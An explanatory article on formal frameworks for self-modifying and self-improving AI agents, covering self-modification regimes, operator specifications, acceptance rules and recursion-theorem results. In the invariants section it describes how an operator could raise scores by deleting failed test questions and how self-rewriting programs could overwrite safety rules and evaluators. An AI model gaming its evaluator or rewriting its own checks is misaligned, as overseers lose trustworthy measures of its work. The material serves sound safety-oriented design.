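# Formal frameworks for self-modifying and self-improving AI systems

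## What counts as a system modifying itself?

A self-modifying AI system changes the rules, code or numerical weights that produce its own behaviour. If the changes make it better by some standard, the system is self-improving. If they also make it better at producing further improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Researchers have discussed the idea since the early 1960s. For much of that time, they worked with thought experiments and mathematical designs such as the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful. The idea has since become an engineering topic. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. A formal account of such systems must first specify exactly what changes, which is difficult because almost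 every program alters something about itself while it runs.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some goal. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has observed. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a change to an agent has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 units of utility and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50. The expected gain, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is 9 − 5 = 4 units, so an agent that maximises expected utility makes the change.

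A *formal system* consists of axioms, which are starting statements, and inference rules for deriving new statements. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement is the theorem. A computer can check a proof line by line without understanding the subject. Because programs are strings of symbols, a formal system can contain theorems about what a program will do, including the program that is searching for the proof. A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the axioms are true, so if they describe the hardware incorrectly, a system can make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof.

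A *language model* is a neural network whose numerical weights have been trained to predict text. On its own, it only turns text into more text. The *harness* is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model that turn its outputs into actions. Ren and colleagues call the harness a "scaffold" and write an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's weights and Σₜ is the scaffold. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division and adds an "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In both frameworks, an agent can change a great deal while its language model stays the same.

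The *object level* of a system does tasks, and the *meta level* monitors or changes the system. Ren and colleagues apply this distinction to an agent's stored skills. A routine for collecting wood is an object-level skill because running it changes the world, while a routine for writing new tools is a meta-level skill because running it changes the agent. The agent stores both kinds in the same configuration, so a later edit can also alter a meta-level skill.

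### State and rule

A spam filter might give every word a weight and block a message when the weights of its words add up to more than 1. Suppose "free" has a weight of 0.7 and "prize" has 0.6. If the subject line arrives first and contains "free", the score is 0.7 and the filter labels the message as safe. If the body then arrives and contains "prize", the score rises to 1.3 and the filter changes the label to spam. The filter used the same rule for both verdicts.

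Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, starts from an ordinary dynamical system, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), in which a law f determines the next state from the present state x. The state can vary widely while f stays the same, so Koch does not count a change of state or output by itself as a modification of the system's functioning.

This distinction rules out much of what looks like learning in language models. When a model picks up a pattern from examples in a conversation, its activations and the text it is working from change, but its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Ren and colleagues classify such material separately as an "ephemeral execution state", which the agent typically discards at the end of the task. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line for agents that criticise and rewrite their own drafts. An agent that produces a better draft, and even keeps it, has not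 improved unless the revision also changes something reusable, such as the weights or the harness. The same note to double-check dates is temporary state if it vanishes with the conversation, but part of the harness if the agent saves it to a memory file that it reads at the start of every later session.

### Koch's model and its four regimes

Koch's way of representing deeper changes is to let the dynamics act on the system's organisation as well as its state:

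(xₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, Oₜ, Wₜ), with Oₜ = (Φₜ, Mₜ, Nₜ)

- xₜ is the state at time t: for the filter, the messages in hand and their current labels.
- Oₜ is the organisation of the system, made up of the next three items.
- Φₜ is the set of functional rules, R₀ to Rₖ, from the most local (the word weights) to more abstract rules of control.
- Mₜ is the set of modification mechanisms. The mechanism written Mᵢ→ⱼ can transform the rule Rⱼ; the filter's learning procedure is one.
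- Nₜ is the criterion, or set of criteria, for selecting or judging changes, such as the share of messages that the filter labels correctly.
- Wₜ is the relevant part of the outside world: arriving mail and complaints from users.
- F is the overall law that takes all of this to the next step.

"Rule" here means any functional structure that constrains a class of operations and can itself be transformed, so a numerical weight qualifies. F has no time index. One can always redescribe a self-modifying program as a fixed law acting on a larger state that includes the program's own code. Whether a rule has changed therefore depends on the description, so Koch asks the analyst to identify a relatively stable component as the rule before claiming that it changed.

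The deepest target that a change reaches determines which of the four regimes a system is in. In the *fixed regime*, Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ. This regime includes the filter that relabels a message when the body arrives, and any automaton with an unalterable transition table. The classification holds only for a chosen timescale, since a system that is fixed over a second may learn over a week.

In the *local regime*, the system changes a low-level rule while the mechanism and the criterion stay the same. Koch writes this as R₀(t+1) = M→₀(R₀(t), Nₜ, Wₜ), meaning that the mechanism produces the new local rule from the old one, given the criterion and the world. Suppose a user rescues the blocked message from the spam folder, and the filter's learning procedure subtracts 0.2 from the weight of every word in a rescued message. "Free" falls to 0.5 and "prize" to 0.4. The same message now scores 0.9 and gets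 through, while the learning procedure remains unchanged.

The *structural regime* begins when the target of a change is a control rule or a modification mechanism. For example, when users disagree about what spam is and the weights swing back and forth, a component of the filter might cut the learning step from 0.2 to 0.05. The filter would then learn something different from the same evidence. Had the cut come before the rescue, the two weights would have fallen only to 0.65 and 0.55, the score would have been 1.2, and the filter would have kept blocking the message. Koch proposes a transfer test based on this difference. A local change should affect what the system has learned but leave how it learns relatively stable, whereas a structural change should alter the learning profile across several tasks. A step that shrinks on a timetable written into the original procedure would not count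 as a structural change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review concerned with robots, makes the parallel point that a system accumulating optimiser statistics under an unchanged procedure is executing that procedure, not revising it.

In the *evaluative regime*, the system changes the criterion for success. For example, two versions of the filter might be tested on the same 1,000 messages. Version A makes 10 mistakes, 8 of which are lost legitimate messages. Version B makes 20 mistakes, but only one is a lost legitimate message. If success means the fewest mistakes, A is better. If the filter changes its criterion so that a lost message adds 10 penalty points and a delivered spam message adds 1, A scores 82 and B scores 29, so B is better. Whether the new criterion is an improvement depends on which criterion is used to judge it, since the two rank the versions differently.

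Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If the old criterion authorises its own replacement, it has in a sense validated the revision. If some further criterion authorises it, someone has to state that criterion and its relation to the old one. Either way, a definite judgement needs something that stays fixed while the judgement is made, although it may itself be revised later. The lock is also one reason revising a criterion can threaten an agent's original goals. Koch knows of no uncontroversial artificial example of this regime. When developers adjust a model's reward function, the change comes from them or from a higher criterion that stays fixed.

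How deeply a modification changes a system is separate from how much the system knows about itself. Koch calls a modification *blind* when the system has no internal representation of what it is changing, and *reflexive* when such a representation plays a causal part in the change. The filter could cut its learning step through a crude trigger, and that modification would be both structural and blind. Conversely, a complete wiring diagram of their own brain would not enable a person to alter a single synapse. An engineer's ability to read a model's weights doesn't show whether the model can represent or change them itself, because the engineer has access from outside.

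*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) uses a slightly different classification. A fixed workflow is level 0, revising the workflow within a task is level 1, lasting changes made by a fixed updater are level 2, and revising the updater is level 3. Level 3 corresponds roughly to Koch's structural regime, but changing the criterion has no level of its own. This omission matters for a theory of what could justify a self-modification, because the justification depends on the criterion.

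### Where the system ends

All of this assumes we know which components belong to the system. Koch uses the term *endogenous self-modification* only for changes that a system's own functioning produces, not for changes that come solely from an external intervention. Whether a change qualifies therefore depends on which components we count as part of the system.

Neural-network training is the standard illustration. The usual method is gradient descent, which updates the network's weights using the equation θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ). Here θ is the list of weights, L is the loss (a number measuring how badly the network does), ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. A program called an *optimiser* repeats this calculation to reduce the loss. The same computation counts as modification by an outside program if the system is the network alone, and as self-modification,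 in Koch's local regime, if the system also includes the optimiser.

Whether a system modifies itself can therefore depend on where its boundary is drawn. If the spam filter runs on a laptop and its maker retrains the weights overnight on a server, the program on the laptop does not modify itself, but the laptop and server together do. If the system also includes the engineers who redesign the learning procedure, the whole company counts as self-modifying, which is not very informative. Koch's safeguard is to state the unit of analysis and keep it constant across examples. Widening the boundary changes which system is being discussed but does not show that the original part was more capable than it seemed.

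Ren and colleagues count an agent as self-improving when its behaviour generates the experience an update rule uses, even if that rule is an external optimiser acting on the weights. By Koch's standard, that description fits the agent and its optimiser together, not the agent alone. The disagreement matters for claims that a language model "trained itself", because the model may have produced all the training data but had no part in the procedure that altered its weights.

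The problem is older than machine learning. In a passage from the cybernetics classic *Principles of the self-organizing system*, quoted in the web essay *More on self-organisation varieties*, Ashby (1962) denies that any machine can be self-organising in the sense of changing itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He argues that a machine S only appears to do so when it is coupled to another machine x, and that S is then self-organising as a part within the whole S + x. The network and its optimiser fit this description well, with the network as S and the optimiser as x.

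Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what makes an altered system the same system. Perrier represents an update as an operator U and a criterion of identity as a projector Π, which picks out the part of the system whose survival makes it count as the same one. The update preserves that part if UΠ = ΠU, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. If only the trivial projectors (everything and nothing) meet this condition, no identity-bearing part survives, so there is no continuing system for the update to modify. For ordinary software, external records such as version control supply the continuity. A system able to rewrite its evaluators, its model of itself and the tests by which others recognise it would begin to alter the means of establishing continuity too. The formalism assumes that systems behave as linear operators on a vector space, which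 is a strong idealisation, but the informal point does not depend on it.

### From modification to recursive improvement

None of Koch's regimes implies that the system gets better. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents an older, widely used classification that sorts systems into three levels by whether they get better.

Yampolskiy's lowest level is plain self-modification, which brings no improvement. Examples are programs that scramble their own code to resist reverse engineering and computer viruses that do so to escape detection. The middle level is self-improvement, or weak self-improvement, such as a genetic algorithm that tunes a program's parameters against a fixed measure of fitness. Yampolskiy illustrates the diminishing returns at this level with an optimising compiler applied to its own source code. The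 first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is no further gain. The highest level is recursive, or strong, self-improvement, in which the system "gets better at getting better" and each version is better than the original at optimising the next. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count at this level, but buying more memory would not.

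Koch's regimes and Yampolskiy's levels do not always correspond. A filter that changes its learning procedure for the worse has reached Koch's structural regime but only Yampolskiy's lowest level. A virus that rewrites its code without changing what it does has modified itself according to Yampolskiy, but its functional organisation is arguably unchanged, which would leave it in Koch's fixed regime. Yampolskiy's levels also overlap. A companion paper, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), notes that recursive improvement is a subset of improvement, which is a subset of modification, but treats the three as separate classes for convenience.

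In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the top level. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still find no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce subsequent updates, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Yampolskiy's definition combines two tests. The first is improving the improvement mechanism once, which is a modest achievement. The second is that the gains continue and grow over time, and evidence for that is missing.

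The expectation that such systems would grow goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good added that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, but people could instead let it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". (By Yampolskiy's test, growth alone would not be recursive.) In the more famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the central argument: an ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better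 machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Quotations often drop this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* retains it.

Good's argument does not require one program to edit its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the feedback can run through a whole research effort of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, which raises the boundary problem again on a larger scale. The argument does assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability exceeds 100 times its starting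 value after 49 generations. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, those gains total about 21 per cent.

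## What must a specification of a self-modifying operator contain?

Two systems in the same Koch regime can differ in which files they may change and in who decides whether a change stays, so building or auditing such a system requires a fuller description. A *self-modifying operator* is a procedure that takes a system and some evidence and returns a changed version of that system. The running version is the *incumbent*, and its proposed replacement is the *successor*. A specification of the operator must cover eight things: the state, the write surface, the language of permitted edits, the evidence, the evaluator, the acceptance rule, the budget and the invariants.

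Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. It consists of a language model with fixed weights, a prompt, a lookup tool and a memory file. It answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, and the shop wants an operator to improve it.

### The operator's signature

A signature lists what a procedure takes in and what it returns. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, give this one for the operators in a system called MetaRSI:

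U(S, σ, B) = (S̃, A, E, c)

- S is the current system, made up of its training data, its model weights and its harness.
- σ is the learning signal, a fixed summary of how the current system's attempts at tasks turned out. For the shop, it might be a log of the 40 wrong answers.
- B is the budget.
- S̃ is the candidate successor, such as a copy of the assistant with a revised prompt.
- A is the set of artifacts, meaning by-products that other operators can use, such as a new training set.
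- E is the evidence that supports the change.
- c is the cost actually incurred, which may not exceed B.

The operator outputs a candidate, S̃, but does not decide whether to install it. Tan and colleagues require the part that judges whether a change was good to be fixed and to lie outside the operator. A separate rule then installs S̃ or keeps S. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the update operator itself includes proposal, assessment and admission, but candidates still may not modify the final assessment.

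Producing a candidate and promoting it are separate acts because they need different evidence. The operator writes the candidate from records of the incumbent's failures, but promotion depends on the candidate's performance, which nobody can measure until the candidate exists. The proposer's own confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement. In *PACE*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a small language model rewrite a correct problem-solving routine into one that checked answers but left out essential context. The new code ran without errors, yet accuracy fell. Similarly, *Harness-R1* (2026) notes that a patch to a harness has to be well formed, but that only a rerun shows whether it helps. Separating the two acts also protects customers, since even 50 bad candidates do them no harm if the shop promotes none.

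### What the operator may change

The *state* is everything that can differ between versions. If the specification omits part of it, nobody can reliably restore an earlier version. Suppose the operator revises the assistant's prompt and also saves advice in the memory file. If the shop lists only the prompt as state, restoring last week's prompt leaves this week's advice in place. Wei and colleagues therefore include skills, archived candidates and feedback memory in the state, alongside the harness.

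The state also needs a time index, so that version t of the system produces version t + 1. Without the index, a system that changes itself seems circular. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that explicit time turns such loops into processes. The specification must also identify what kind of object a change replaces. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. Evidence that one trained model outperforms the current one doesn't show that running the procedure again would produce another good model.

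The *write surface* is the part of the state that an operator is allowed to change. Without a declared surface, a program cannot automatically reject an out-of-bounds edit, and it is hard to tell which operator caused a gain. MetaRSI gives its three operators separate surfaces: data, harness and weights. A write surface should also contain only parts that affect behaviour. *AGAR* (2026) describes a program-evolution system in which an operator maintained guidelines for four modules, but no code read the guidelines for two of them.

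The *edit language* fixes the form a change can take. AGAR's first operator rewrote the guidelines freely after each critique. Successive versions had a textual similarity of only 0.18, so an update was closer to writing new guidelines than to improving the old ones. The replacement operator works on a numbered list and may add at most one rule and edit or remove one other at a time, which makes each rule traceable. *Sports Agent* (2026) also restricts content. An edit to its general prompt must express a lasting principle and may not contain numerical answers or facts about particular entities. Without such a limit, an operator could raise the score by copying answers into the prompt. But a restrictive language may exclude the repair the system needs.

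### Edit scripts and trajectories

In the appendix to their July 2026 paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues define an edit language precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They divide a program's working code into three blocks. The *kernel* reads, simulates and supervises the program. The *parameter block* holds settings, including which evaluator and modification procedure to use. The *payload* holds everything else. The program also carries a description of this code, from which it can recover its own full text. The recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

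An *edit script* is a finite list of operations of the form (b, i, ℓ, s). Each operation replaces ℓ symbols in block b, starting at position i, with the string s. If ℓ is 0, the operation only inserts, and if s is empty, it only deletes. An editor applies the list from right to left, so earlier edits in the list cannot shift the positions of later ones.

Suppose the assistant's payload contains three lines of code. For readability, the positions here count whole lines instead of symbols, starting from 0.

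```
0  name = read_name(question)
1  orders = lookup(name)
2  return orders[0]
```

A script with two operations tidies the customer's name before the lookup and returns the newest order instead of the first:

```
(payload, 1, 0, "name = tidy(name)")
(payload, 2, 1, "return newest(orders)")
```

The editor starts with the second operation and replaces line 2. It then inserts the new line at position 1:

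```
0  name = read_name(question)
1  name = tidy(name)
2  orders = lookup(name)
3  return newest(orders)
```

In the opposite direction, the insertion would push the lookup down to position 2, and the next operation would overwrite it. The program would then crash when selecting the newest order from a list it had never fetched.

A *modification step* turns a program e into its successor e′:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

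Here f_T simulates e for at most T steps, V evaluates the record of the simulation, and M writes the successor from the verdict and the program's text. M can apply an edit script, provided that it also updates the program's description of itself. A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of modification steps. It is *viable* if every program before the last keeps the standard layout and can carry out the full cycle of simulating, evaluating and modifying itself. Viability does not imply improvement, and the last program may be broken, in which case the trajectory ends there.

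Replacing the kernel is delicate because the kernel carries out the replacement. Zhang and colleagues give a safe three-step procedure in which every intermediate program still works. The program first copies the new kernel into the payload as inactive text, then changes a setting so that the next run starts from the new kernel, and finally overwrites the old one.

### Evidence, scoring, acceptance and cost

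The *evidence* is what the operator may read when it proposes a change. An operator that can read the answer key can write the answers into the prompt, which raises the score on those questions but doesn't help with others. *DENSE* (2026) specifies the allowed evidence unusually precisely. The component that writes feedback receives the task and the messages, actions and observations from one attempt, but has no access to rewards computed afterwards, hidden tests, reference answers or human judgements of correctness.

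The *evaluator* is the component that scores a proposed change. Without it, the specification doesn't define "better". In the spam filter example, the ranking of the two versions reversed when the criterion changed.

The *acceptance rule* is the condition that a candidate must meet before it replaces the incumbent. Ling and colleagues use this one for changes to an agent's control logic:

Û(A_new) > Û(A_old) + δ and Cost(A_new) ≤ B

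Û is the average score on a shared set of validation tasks, and δ, set to 0.02, is a margin that filters out small or lucky gains. Under the same margin, the shop's assistant would have to improve from 60 correct answers to at least 63.

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) shows what can happen without such a rule. A language model attempted simulated household tasks and updated its weights after each one. When it kept every update, two of three runs ended with no successes on 134 unfamiliar tasks, even at the smaller of two update sizes. With a check on updates, the model kept 19.4 to 33.3 per cent of them and completed 88.1 to 94.0 per cent of the unfamiliar tasks.

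Some acceptance rules let a system cycle between versions, for instance if noisy scores rank version X higher one day and version Y the next. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) avoids this by accepting a rewrite only if it reduces the number of blocking errors, so a text with seven such errors can go through at most seven accepted rewrites. The checker finds fewer blocking errors after each accepted rewrite, but the final text may still be incorrect.

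The *budget* has to list resources separately, because an edit can reduce the use of one and increase the use of another. MetaRSI counts tokens, elapsed time, computing power and queries to the verifier. Wei and colleagues report a simulated office workload in which an agent built its own spreadsheet tools. On the first task, its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but it used 15.7 per cent more tokens and took 54.9 per cent longer. A separate series of measurements showed net savings from the second task onwards, so whether an edit saves resources also depends on the period the budget covers.

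The resources used to search for an improvement also differ from those used to run the improved system. In Ling and colleagues' equations, B limits the resources used to run the agent. In their implementation, B limits the search to 20 steps, and they measure the agent's resource use without capping it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, include resource use in the goal. They maximise the expected success rate subject to a cap on average tokens per task, and they require that the modified code runs and that performance on held-out tasks does not fall. Without a common budget, gains from extra attempts can look like gains from a better harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that sensible edits to a harness brought only limited gains over simple baselines that search for solutions at test time.

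### Two edits in two orders

The shop is considering two edits. The prompt revision tells the model to write dates with the year first. The tool replacement installs a lookup tool that also searches archived orders but rejects any date that doesn't start with the year. The old tool accepts any date but misreads half of the dates the model currently writes. The table gives the number of correct answers for each combination.

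| Test questions | Old prompt, old tool | New prompt, old tool | Old prompt, new tool | New prompt, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on current orders, no date | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 on current orders, with a date | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 on archived orders, no date | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 on archived orders, with a date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 that neither edit helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 55 | 90 |

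Suppose the acceptance rule installs any edit that raises the total score. The final score then depends on which of the two edits is proposed first. If the prompt revision comes first, it raises the score from 60 to 70, and the new tool then raises it to 90. If the tool comes first, the rule rejects it because it would lower the score to 55. The prompt revision then raises the score to 70, where it stays unless someone proposes the tool again.

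Two operations *commute* if their order makes no difference. The shop's edits commute as pieces of text, because installing both without a test gives 90 in either order. They stop commuting once each has to pass the acceptance rule on its own.

The rejected tool also illustrates a danger that Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Gains on tasks that a system used to fail can hide losses on tasks that it used to solve. On its own, the new tool gains 5 of the 40 questions that the assistant got wrong and loses 10 of the 60 that it got right. A test on only the 40 failures would have approved it. Approval would have made it possible to reach 90 correct answers with the later prompt revision, but until then customers would have had an assistant that answered 55 questions correctly instead of 60.

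One remedy is to test dependent edits together. In *HookEvo*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had language models improve the harness of a small, fixed model on four benchmarks. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the improver, average success was 41.03 per cent when each proposal could replace one component and 63.95 per cent when it could change several together. For the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 34.36 and 43.10 per cent. Joint testing may account for only part of Sol's gain. The wider scope also let components share information during a task, the figures for that scope are the highest test averages found during the search, and about two thirds of the gain came from one benchmark. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten possible edits allow 1,023 combinations. The improver therefore has to recognise which edits depend on each other.

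Ling and colleagues' system instead changes the prompt and the control logic in a set order. It tunes the prompt until the gains level off, tries a change to the control logic, and tunes the prompt again after each accepted change. This schedule outperformed changing only the prompt or only the logic in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but those comparisons do not isolate the effect of order.

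### When evidence goes stale

Tan and colleagues give another reason why operators need not commute: each one changes the evidence the next one reads. The shop's original log contains 40 failures, including 10 from misread dates and 20 from archived orders. An operator using this log might add two rules to the prompt: write the year first, and tell customers that archived orders are unavailable. The second rule does no harm with the old tool. But if someone has already installed the new tool, the rule makes the assistant give up on 20 questions it could now answer, and the score is 70 instead of 90. A fresh run with the new tool and the old prompt would have shown 45 failures, 35 of them from rejected dates, and given no reason to write the second rule.

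Tan and colleagues turn this into a condition on operators. A step is *capability-altering* if it changes the behaviour of the deployed system. Evidence is *fresh* if the system compiled it no earlier than the latest capability-altering step, and an operator may run only if everything it uses is fresh. After a change to the harness, for example, the system has to build a new dataset before it trains the model. The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary, because the old log is still accurate for the 10 questions that neither edit helps. But it is hard to tell which entries are still valid without running the new system.

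Once an operator has used the results of validation tasks to shape an edit, those tasks no longer provide an independent test of that edit, even if the system has not changed. Wei and colleagues therefore require fresh validation tasks for any edit or merge that earlier validation results have informed.

### What the operator must not change

*Invariants* are the things that must stay the same while the operator works. Without them, successive versions cannot be compared by a common standard. MetaRSI's list contains a final evaluator, its held-out tasks, the rule for releasing a successor and the record of resources used. The shop's list should also include the language model, because the accepted edits in *Self-Harness* (2026) were specific to the model and the task environment.

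The evaluator is the most important item. Suppose the file of 100 test questions lies inside the operator's write surface. An edit that deletes the 40 questions the assistant gets wrong raises its score from 60 to 100 per cent. The acceptance rule installs the edit because the score is higher, but customers receive the same answers as before. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will favour such an edit if it finds one. The problem cannot be detected from the score alone, since a better assistant and an easier test can produce the same number.

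Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its internal checks but not the final assessment, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. These measures don't protect everything. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying agent could change the conditions under which it treats an error as information. It might still pass familiar tests but no longer learn from correction. A protected evaluator can also be poor, for example if the 100 questions do not resemble what customers ask.

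An invariant written into a program's own code is not guaranteed to hold. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any region of a program in their model, some viable trajectory rewrites it, even if the region contains a safety rule and the evaluator that enforces it. The theorem does not show that the system will follow such a trajectory, and the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. A stricter evaluator could block the trajectory, but only while that evaluator stays in place. An unconditional guarantee therefore needs a barrier outside the program, such as hardware or a separate process that the program cannot write to.

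### A checklist for any proposal

The right-hand column applies each question to HookEvo.

| Component | Question | HookEvo |
|---|---|---|
| State | Does the list contain everything needed to restore an earlier version? | Instructions, configuration and plugin code |
| Write surface | Which parts can this operator change? | Instructions only, one component, or instructions and code together, depending on the experiment |
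| Edit language | What form must a change take? | A replacement for a named target, with a reason |
| Evidence | What can the operator read, and does it describe the current version? | The incumbent's code, records of its latest runs and feedback on the previous proposal |
| Evaluator | Who scores the candidate, and on which tasks? | A separate controller, on the same tasks for candidate and incumbent |
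| Acceptance rule | What result would lead to rejection? | No gain on training tasks, no change in the harness's outputs, or a loss on validation tasks (which only one of the four benchmarks had) |
| Budget | What are the limits on searching and on running the result? | 40 rounds of search on three benchmarks and 80 on the fourth |
| Invariants | What stays fixed, and what enforces that? | The small model's weights, which no permitted edit can reach |

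## Can a program describe itself fully, and can it tell which changes are improvements?

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, every modification step begins with a program recovering its own full text from a description that it carries. This description can be a shorter text together with a rule for expanding it. It can't be a literal copy of the whole program, because no finite text can contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part. A program of 1,000 characters that contained a complete copy of itself, plus at least one character to use the copy, would have to be at least 1,001 characters long.

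### Programs that reproduce themselves

A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. This one, in the language Python, is a slightly shortened version of an example that Zhang and colleagues give:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first instruction stores the text between the outer quotation marks under the name s. That text is a template for the whole line, with a gap, `%r`, where the quoted text belongs. The second instruction fills the gap with s, adds the quotation marks and prints the result, which is the original line. (In a Python template, `%%` stands for an ordinary percent sign.) The program uses the same text twice, once as the template and once as the text that fills the gap.

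The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s to explain how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. His design has a constructor (A) that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier (B) that duplicates a description without interpreting it, and a controller (C). The machine also carries a description of all three parts. The controller first has the copier duplicate this description. It then has the constructor build a new A, B and C from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine so that it can repeat the process.

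If the machine has an extra part, D, and its description includes D, the offspring inherits D. A random change to D's part of the description also passes to later generations, while damage to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

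### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that self-description is available in every general-purpose programming language. Write run(p, x) for the result of running program p on input x. Let g be a function that turns program texts into program texts, and suppose that some program can calculate g and always finishes. Such a function is called *total computable*. The theorem states that there is a program e such that, for every input x,

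run(e, x) = run(g(e), x)

The texts of e and g(e) may differ, but the two programs behave identically. For example, let g(p) be a program that prints the text p. Then g(e) prints the text of e, so e also prints its own text and is a quine.

The proof constructs e in three steps:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the result as a new program, and runs that program on the input x.
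2. Let v be a program that turns any text u into g(d(u)).
3. Let e = d(v).

When e receives an input x, it first runs v on v's own text. The result is g(d(v)), which is g(e). Then e runs g(e) on x, as required. Programmers can write "take my own source code" as a step in any program because the theorem supplies an ordinary program that does the same thing.

### A program that evaluates and rewrites itself

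Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to build an "introspective self-improvement program". It combines the simulator f_T, the evaluator V and the modifier M from their modification step. Suppose a puzzle-solving program is set to look 4 moves ahead. In a simulated run, it solves 6 of 10 practice puzzles, V returns a score of 6, and M writes a successor that looks 5 moves ahead.

To obtain such a program, let g(p) be a program that outputs M(V(f_T(p))). The theorem then gives a program that outputs the successor of its own text. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem directly to M(V(f_T(p))). Strictly speaking, this gives a program that behaves like its own successor rather than one that outputs it, but their formal definition includes the output step. Without the time limit T, a simulation might never finish, so g would not be total and the theorem would not apply. If V checks proofs and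 M searches for them, the design becomes equivalent to the Gödel machine.

Zhang and colleagues prove two main theorems about what such a program can change. The *completeness theorem* covers programs with the layout described earlier (kernel, parameter block and payload, plus a description of all three). Some viable trajectory leads from any such program to any target source code, whether the target is a better program, a harmful one or an empty one. In the proof, the program runs through every possible payload, shortest first, until the payload contains the target text, and then outputs that text in a last step. The proof chooses the V and M that this route needs, so a particular program may never follow it, as with the earlier result about rewriting safety rules. The theorem shows only that the layout doesn't rule out any target.

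The *reflective-structure theorem* instead derives a system's structure from its ability to edit itself. It assumes that the system is finite, that nothing outside supplies its source code, and that the system itself computes every edit. It also assumes that the system can write any content into any region and still have the same ability afterwards. Under these assumptions, the system must contain a body, a description from which it can generate the whole body, and an interpreter for that description. The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, the system has to output its entire text, and since it cannot store a literal copy, it must generate one. The last assumption is too strong if taken literally, because writing nonsense over the interpreter would destroy the ability to edit. It has to be read as covering only edits that leave the editing machinery working.

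The assumption about outside help excludes many practical systems. A coding agent that can open its own files doesn't need to carry a description of them, because the operating system provides their text. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception but consider such an agent dependent on external support.

Their *introspection threshold* is a conjecture. By analogy with von Neumann's critical level, they propose that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the introspective architecture. Informally, they expect systems below the threshold to stall or degrade and systems above it to keep improving. Neither theorem implies this, since both concern which edits are possible, not whether the edits bring gains.

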